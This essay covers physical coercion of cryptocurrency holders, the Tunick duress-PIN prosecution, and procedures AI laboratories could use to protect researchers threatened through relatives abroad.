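Suppose a woman owns $500,000 in bitcoin, with $10,000 in a decoy wallet and $490,000 in a hidden one. A robber forces her to unlock the decoy. He can now leave with $10,000 or spend another hour threatening her for more. (The robbers' estimates below are invented.)

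If a robber chose his victim after overhearing her talk about bitcoin in a café, he may think there is a 10 percent chance that she has another wallet, holding perhaps $50,000. If another hour of threats has a 50 percent chance of getting him that money, his expected gain from staying is 0.1 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $2,500, which is small for the risk of spending that hour at the scene.

A better-informed robber knows from a cryptocurrency exchange's leaked customer list that she bought $400,000 more than he has found. He thinks it 90 percent likely that she still has it, so he expects another hour to yield 0.9 × 0.5 × $400,000, or $180,000. If he puts the extra risk of arrest at $20,000, he will stay unless something brings his estimate below 10 percent. A decoy wallet containing $10,000 would leave the rest unaccounted for. She could put $100,000 in the decoy, but then she would probably lose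 $90,000 more, and he would still wonder about the remainder.

*Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), a report by the blockchain security company CertiK, describes robbers combining leaked databases with property records and public wallet activity. French authorities alleged that a tax employee had sold criminals confidential information about cryptocurrency investors.

Bitcoin's public ledger can also expose a decoy. If the woman funds it directly from her savings, the ledger permanently records a transaction that splits $500,000 into $10,000 and $490,000. The record contains no names, but a robber who looks up the decoy can guess that she also owns the $490,000.

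Casa, whose multi-key wallets compete with decoy wallets, has more practical objections. The owner may forget a duress PIN she never uses, and a decoy wallet with no transactions for years looks suspicious. Handing over some money may also persuade the robber that his victim is rich. Casa's writer had heard of extortionists who were paid and then came back for more.

### When the victim cannot prove that she has finished

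The woman in the example might really have sold that $400,000 of bitcoin a year ago to buy a house. The better-informed robber would be just as sure she was hiding it, and she would have nothing left to give him.

The central objection to deniable storage is that an owner can never prove she has given up everything, because the device could always hold another secret. A coercer therefore never has to stop. This is worst for owners who have hidden nothing, since they have nothing more to give up.

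*Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026), a paper on concealing computations inside encrypted data, formally models repeated coercion. Alice hides a fixed number of computations, some of them decoys, among random filler. Each time the coercer presses her, she reveals one, and it passes his checks whether it is real or a decoy. If she hid five and has revealed three, she is protected because he cannot tell the last two from filler. But after she has revealed all five, the remaining filler still looks as though it could contain more, and she cannot make a new decoy on the spot if he presses her again.

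Defenders of deniable storage can point out that a victim with an ordinary wallet also cannot prove that she has no second one in a drawer. But a device advertised as having hidden wallets gives the robber more reason to suspect one.

They can also argue that uncertainty discourages the coercer. He cannot be sure when he has succeeded, so he may give up sooner than someone who knows exactly which secret he is after. If he expects to get only a decoy, he may not try at all. The victim also has less reason to talk if talking will not end the threats.

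Uncertainty about whether she has another wallet can protect the woman from a robber in a hurry, but it offers little protection from kidnappers, because each extra hour costs them less. The robber who puts that cost at $20,000 leaves once he thinks the chance of another $400,000 wallet is below one in ten. A gang holding her in a remote house might put it at $500 and would continue until it thought the chance was below one in 400.

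Deterrence also requires robbers to know that decoys are common. An owner who sets one up then makes the crime less profitable in general, but this does little to protect her once a gang has chosen her.

Coercers respond differently to refusal, as two cases show. Casa describes a woman who refused to give home invaders a password and told them to shoot her instead. They took other belongings and left. *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks* (Lopp, 2025), a talk by Casa's co-founder, mentions a man whose attackers tortured him for two or three weeks. He told them nothing and eventually escaped.

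### Making the money slow to move

The owner can avoid the argument about hidden secrets if she really cannot hand over the money quickly. In a multi-signature wallet, a transfer needs several keys, such as any two out of three. She could keep $10,000 on her phone and protect the other $490,000 with one key at home, one in a bank deposit box and one held by a lawyer in another city. She could also set a three-day wait for large transfers, during which the lawyer can cancel them.

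A robber who arrives on Friday night gets $10,000 and one key that is useless by itself. The bank is closed until Monday, and taking the owner captive to collect another key is much riskier for him than leaving with the money. She can truthfully explain this, but he may hurt her before he believes her.

CertiK recommends similar arrangements, including an emergency freeze that does not depend on the person under threat. A Bitcoin Magazine writer who compared several defences also preferred storing keys in different places to using a decoy wallet. A delay on transfers could stop a robbery like the one near Paris in March 2026, in which home invaders made a couple transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin before leaving.

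Kidnappers can wait out the delay, as they could with a bank's time lock. In April 2026 a gang in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days, a day longer than the wait in the example. His family reportedly paid 3 million USDT (a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar a unit), and the authorities recovered 2.46 million. A lock on the victim's wallet can't stop his relatives from paying out of their own. Whoever holds the other keys may also become a target, and CertiK reports that attackers already threaten spouses, parents, children and employees to pressure the owner.

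### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counted 72 attacks worldwide in 2025, 75 percent more than in 2024. The company counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. It includes only publicly known attacks it can verify through sources such as police statements, court documents, reputable news reports and victims' accounts.

This method misses many attacks. Interior minister Laurent Nuñez reported 77 cryptocurrency-related incidents in France in the first half of 2026, while CertiK verified 33. French police recorded 41 in the first three months, more than CertiK's worldwide total of 35.

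The method also makes the trend hard to judge. CertiK's French total was 22 percent of the official total in the first half of 2025 and 43 percent a year later, so part of the increase may come from better coverage. Outside France, CertiK's count fell from 29 to 19. The official French figures still rose from 45 to 77, which is strong evidence that the problem grew there.

Lopp keeps a separate list, which had about 225 attacks by mid-2025. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), attacks on the list roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Lopp found that 66 percent of the listed attacks succeeded. But the list relies on English-language alerts and on cases that reached the news or the courts. Lopp also cites research in which only 20 to 25 percent of the victims who responded had gone to the police. The success rate among unreported attacks could be quite different.

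Ordekian and colleagues (2024) made the first academic study of the crime, *Investigating Wrench Attacks*. They interviewed 10 victims and experts and analysed 146 news articles and 37 online forums, according to *$5 Wrench Attacks* (Bentham's Gaze, 2025). The attackers ranged from organised gangs to friends, relatives, domestic partners and corrupt police officers. A decoy wallet is less likely to fool an attacker who knows roughly how much the victim owns, as a partner might.

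In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, and his partner. They demanded €10 million and injured him to force compliance before police rescued the couple, Cyber Security News reports. Ledger promotes hidden decoy wallets as a way to protect an owner's main holdings, but there is no sign that one played a part in his rescue. A decoy holding $10,000 is unlikely to convince kidnappers that the founder of a wallet company has nothing more. Kidnappers can also demand a ransom from people who have none of the captive's PINs.

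A confirmed case of a decoy wallet or duress PIN fooling a violent robber is hard to find. Abbie writes that decoys have worked in real incidents but names none, and OneKey sells such decoys. Casa says there is little historical evidence that decoys help or hurt. Successes may be especially underreported, because a victim who fooled a robber with $10,000 has good reason not to tell a reporter about another $490,000. A robbery in which a decoy failed would look like any other unless the victim mentioned the decoy.

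### Wiping a phone during an official search

The use of a duress PIN at Atlanta's airport has led to a criminal prosecution. On 24 January 2025, Samuel Tunick, an activist who had opposed a large police training centre near the city, flew home from a holiday in the Dominican Republic. Customs officers took him aside and demanded his phone's passcode. Prosecutors say he gave them a GrapheneOS duress PIN, which they entered. The officers let him leave the airport, but he was indicted in November and arrested in December.

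NC Criminal Law's *Giving Police a Duress Code Instead of a Passcode to a Phone* (2026) explains that the charge falls under section 2232 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to destroy property, or take any other action, to stop the government from lawfully taking or keeping it. The maximum sentence is five years. A better-known law on destroying evidence carries up to 20 years but requires an intent to obstruct an investigation or other official matter. Section 2232 does not require prosecutors to show that the phone held evidence of a crime.

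The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* (2026) says Tunick entered the PIN, but NC Criminal Law, which examined the court filings, says the officers did. NC Criminal Law doubts this would clear him, because handing over the code could itself count as "any action".

The more serious question is whether the officers acted lawfully. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the matter let officers search a phone by hand at the border without a warrant or any particular suspicion. Two trial judges in New York have disagreed. Tunick's lawyers argue that his detention and questioning were unlawful, and that the court should therefore exclude the evidence from his phone.

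Cox (2026), in *DHS Said They Searched Man Who Wiped GrapheneOS Phone*, reports that officers told Tunick they were looking for child abuse images, though one officer later acknowledged that they had no reason to believe he had any. An internal alert sent before he landed had listed him as under investigation for suspected terrorist activities. Tunick is not suspected of any crime other than wiping the phone, and told 404 Media that the charges were meant to intimidate people who protect their data.

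Remillard (2026), in *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN*, questions whether the law fits what happened. The indictment accuses Tunick of deleting the phone's contents, but a duress PIN makes the encrypted data unrecoverable without removing them from the storage chip, so the government could still take the phone and everything on it. Prosecutors can answer that permanently unreadable data are effectively destroyed, and that the law also covers damage. That reading seems at least as natural, but courts have rarely interpreted this law.

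The charge was still pending on 20 October 2026, when Cox reported that Tunick's lawyers had filed a further argument for excluding the evidence. GrapheneOS's developers call the system "completely legal" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *American Being Prosecuted for Wiping His Phone*). Even if making and using the software is legal, using it to wipe a phone during a search may not be.

A decoy that leaves the real data intact might avoid this charge. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) argues that someone under court order to enter a password would be free to enter a duress password, even if the government knew the device had one. That conclusion concerns what such an order can require, and lying to federal officers can be a separate crime.

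The risk extends beyond airports to traffic stops. According to NC Criminal Law, a driver in North Carolina who gave police a duress code at a stop would probably be committing a crime, even if the officer did not yet have a legal right to search the phone.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb advises travellers to leave sensitive data at home and not to use duress passwords at the US border. Travellers can politely decline to give a passcode, and most courts that have considered the question treat that refusal as protected by the right against self-incrimination. Officers may then keep the phone, but the data stay encrypted and the owner has destroyed nothing. For most travellers, refusing is better than using a duress PIN, unless they expect officers to break the encryption or force them to reveal the code.

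## AI researchers threatened through relatives abroad

A government that wants an AI researcher's help can threaten her by telephone if her parents are within its reach. She then goes to work alone, as the bank employees with captive families did, but the pressure may last for months. Nobody watches her type, so she doesn't need a second PIN at login to signal duress and could simply tell someone. She would then have to hide her employer's response from the coercer.

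### How often states use relatives

The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* uses "coercion by proxy" for threats to a target's relatives or associates who remain in the country of origin. It treats this as one form of transnational repression, in which governments try to silence people beyond their borders.

The best-known count of transnational repression leaves out threats made through relatives. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), a report for the US democracy group Freedom House, recorded 126 incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, and found that at least 54 governments had tried to silence dissidents abroad. It counts only direct, physical acts, such as detention, deportation and assault, so it does not include a police visit to an exile's mother. Gorokhovskaia spoke of "a whole universe of digital or indirect transnational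 repression" beyond the count, according to New Eurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’*.

Interviews give some idea of what the count misses. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists spoke to 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries, and half said the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression*. All 105 were already targets of repression, so the figure does not apply to Chinese emigrants in general. China's embassy in Washington has called American claims that China silences critics abroad a "malicious smear", according to The New York Times' *‘Orwellian Climate of Fear’*.

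Nearly all of this evidence concerns dissidents. The New Lines Institute (2026) defines transnational repression as attempts to punish, deter and silence activists and organisations in the diaspora. If a state threatened an engineer's brother to make the engineer hand over a file, the threat might not meet that definition.

The evidence on technical staff consists mainly of warnings. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a commission that advises the US Congress on China that Beijing had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to move there. Lohn's example of coercion was Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to bring back people Beijing calls fugitives, rather than a case involving a named researcher. ChinaFile's *Can US Find Balance Between Scientific Openness and Security* describes a worry among US intelligence officials that people with family in China might be unable to refuse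 a request to gather intelligence. Anthropic warned before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that state-backed actors could pressure its staff after they join, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

No state is publicly known to have used relatives to coerce an employee of an AI laboratory. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing, for China's benefit, more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI infrastructure. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) does not mention threats to relatives in either case. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought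 the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia, but this is not evidence that anyone threatened them.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that AI researchers are not threatened through relatives abroad. A researcher who gave in has committed a crime, one who refused may have relatives still in danger, and an employer that learned of either case would have little reason to announce it.

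### When she can speak in private

Suppose a caller tells a researcher that her father will lose his business licence unless she describes a training method. If her conversations at work are private, she can report the call to the security office in person, without a duress code.

AI companies already receive ordinary reports this way. A woman approached a Google engineer at a gym in New York. He felt that something was "off" and told the company's security team, and he later learned that she was probably a spy. A mistaken report of this kind need not do much harm, because the first response is a conversation. The US agency that oversees security at defence contractors received more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts for fiscal 2025 and identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, or roughly one for every eight reports. That ratio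 is manageable for an office that starts by asking questions, though police would not tolerate it if every report sent out an armed team.

The researcher with a threatened father has more to lose than the engineer at the gym. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff, and someone in her position may fear that the people who take her report will treat her as a risk. Reporting also doesn't always bring help. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe a Pakistani postgraduate at Cambridge who struggled to get the university and the police to deal with threats over his research.

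Delay makes reporting harder. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists extortion among 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI systems, and notes that it can extend to threats against family members. It describes how an extortionist often persuades the target to do something small, then reveals that it was a serious offence and threatens to expose her. By the third month, reporting the caller means reporting herself too. If the laboratory promised in advance that nobody would lose their job merely for a small first lapse that they reported promptly, that would probably help her more than any duress code.

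The fewer people who know she has reported the threat, the less likely the caller is to find out. She should have a say before anyone contacts the police or her relatives.

### When her phone is watched

A state that threatens a researcher's relatives may also have put spyware on her phone or ordered her to hand over her messages every evening. She can still talk to people face to face, but an unexplained appointment with the security office would show up in her calendar.

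A phrase agreed in advance lets her request a private conversation without mentioning the threat. She might write to the equipment desk that her monitor is flickering again. Someone there visits her, as they would for anyone with a faulty monitor, and takes her to a room where phones are not allowed. The phrase can be quite ordinary, because a false alarm takes up only ten minutes and possibly a replacement monitor. Acting on it only requires a colleague to visit her, whereas acting on a wartime radio operator's missing security check required London to abandon an agent.

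If everyone with sensitive access already had a regular private meeting with a security officer, she could report the threat there, but she would still need the phrase for urgent cases. Suppose 500 people each have a 20-minute meeting every quarter (invented figures). That takes 667 hours of the officers' time a year, about a third of one full-time job. If the pressure starts at a random moment, she waits six and a half weeks on average for her next meeting. That may be soon enough if the coercer is patiently building a relationship, but not if the coercer wants a file within days.

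The coercer may know about the meetings and order the researcher to say that all is well. He cannot check whether she obeyed unless he can hear the room. Staff should leave all electronics outside, and someone should search the room for recorders, since prosecutors allege that one was hidden behind a television at OpenAI.

### When she is travelling

A researcher who visits her parents also comes within the state's reach. China barred the two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while regulators reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta, according to *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (2026). The official reason was foreign-investment law, and there is no sign that anyone questioned them for secrets, but the ban shows how easily a state can stop AI specialists from leaving. Private Chinese AI firms have also asked top engineers to hand in their passports,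 according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

People who avoid that country can still be in danger elsewhere. In March 2025, Kenyan police detained a Sudanese opposition politician at Nairobi airport for a day because Sudan had requested an Interpol notice against him. In January, armed men had abducted a Tanzanian activist in Nairobi and tried to get into her phone.

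No laboratory is known to use the following procedure. It combines measures from the RAND study with what went wrong in older systems:

1. **Before the trip**, she meets a security officer in person. They agree on times for check-in calls, a duress word, and how long the office should wait after a missed call before contacting her family or a lawyer. The word should fit a conversation about travel but rarely come up by chance, such as "aisle seat".
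2. **On the day she leaves**, the office closes her remote access until she returns. It also removes her from the list of people who can approve sensitive requests, stops anyone from resetting her password and gives her a laptop with no work on it. It does this for every traveller and every destination.
3. **During the trip**, a travel desk that is staffed day and night phones her about flights and hotels. If she says the word, the person on duty carries on talking normally. Nobody ever asks whether she has forgotten her word, because a captor may be listening.
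4. **After a duress word or a missed call**, the desk alerts one security officer. He holds back anything sensitive addressed to her and treats any request in her name as if someone else had dictated it. Her mailbox and calendar keep working.
5. **When she returns**, she has a private conversation before her access reopens, as every traveller does.

The second step may look excessive, since the office could wait for a signal before cutting her off. But the timing would then give her away. Suppose her captor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she used a duress word on the phone, and an hour later her login stops working. If travellers never lose access otherwise, he can be sure that she signalled. If the office also locks out one traveller in five at random, his estimate is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68 percent. Locking out half of them brings it down only to 46 percent. If every traveller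 loses access before leaving, it stays at 30 percent, because the dead login tells him nothing. (The 30 percent is invented, but the pattern holds for any starting figure.)

The RAND study's benchmark for the fourth of its five security levels comes close to this. Staff may connect only from approved, fixed locations, and never while travelling. The study warns that protection at this level would reshape how an organisation works. Laboratories whose managers expect to answer technical questions while travelling will dislike it.

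The duress word is less important when the researcher's access is already closed, but it is still useful. If a captor makes her write to a colleague and ask for a document, she can include the word so that the office knows not to trust the message. The office also learns from it that he may have released her on condition that she steal something when she gets home. It can then keep her access limited after the trip, with only her and the security officer knowing why.

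Most missed calls will have harmless causes, such as a flat battery. Suppose, again using invented rates, that staff make 300 trips a year with five calls each and miss 2 percent of the calls. The desk will record 30 missed calls a year. If a state detains one traveller every ten years, that is 300 false warnings for each real one. An office that called a foreign ministry each time would soon stop calling, but it could quietly hold back some email every time and alert the family only after the delay that the traveller chose.

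None of this protects what she knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief technical conversation can give away a valuable method. Closing her account protects the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because nobody can recite them under questioning. But a training method she can explain in ten minutes is safe only if she never learned it or does not make the trip.

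### Relatives the employer cannot protect

A company in San Francisco cannot protect a researcher's father in another country from his own government. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan found that even in democracies, police protect only a very small number of the exiles whom foreign states target. If the company visibly reacts, by suspending the researcher or calling in the FBI, the coercer may learn that she reported the threat and retaliate against her father. She might reasonably conclude that it is safer to stay silent.

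After her report, the company can respond without attempting a rescue. It could require a second person to approve her downloads, let her access to some files expire on the usual date, and move her to less sensitive work at the next scheduled rotation. The RAND study recommends expiring privileges at its third level and job rotation with compulsory holidays at its fourth. If everyone's access changes several times a year, one more change does not stand out. She can then truthfully tell the caller that she no longer has what he wants.

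This reply is only partly convincing. Although quiet limits hide her report, the coercer can still see that she failed to deliver, and he may punish her father for that whatever the cause. Like a bank's time locks, the limits help most if the coercer knows about them before he chooses a target.

The company might also want her to hand over something false, but this would put her father at risk. The RAND study suggests planting slightly altered training recipes to trace leaks, and one of these would look convincing, but a state has experts who could test it and find that it did not work. Nobody should try this without her free consent.

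A signal therefore protects the model more reliably than it protects the family, and a laboratory should admit this to its staff when it offers the signal. The researcher still benefits because she no longer has to manage the caller alone and has a dated record that she reported the threat.

### Enrolling everyone

Offering these arrangements only to staff with family in countries known for coercion would be simplest, but it would tell a large part of the workforce that their employer suspects them, and they are the people whose trust it most needs. About 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations come from China, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A restricted programme would also miss an American whose husband has parents in Iran, or anyone threatened by a criminal gang. Some companies have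 already considered sorting staff by category, according to IANS, and have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad for fear of seduction by spies.

Enrolment has to be automatic as well as universal. If staff can choose, those who sign up reveal that they have something to fear.

The coercer already knows whom he is threatening, so enrolling 1,000 people in the scheme instead of 40 does not hide the researcher from him. Universal enrolment does give everyone the same private meetings and travel rules, so he learns nothing when she follows them. It is easier to hide a distress signal from her colleagues. If each of 1,000 employees practises the signal once a year, the security office handles about four drills every working day, and a genuine signal looks like another drill.

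Anthropic says that people using false identities have applied to work there, so a laboratory should assume that a hostile state knows how the scheme works. Each person therefore needs her own word and phrase, known only to her and the few people who must recognise them.

Even when the same rules apply to everyone, they burden researchers with relatives abroad more. An engineer whose parents live in Ohio can visit them without a check-in call, while one whose parents live in Shanghai loses her access every time she goes home. The laboratory can reduce the difference by suspending access during domestic holidays too, and by making sure that two weeks offline does not hurt anyone's chances of promotion.
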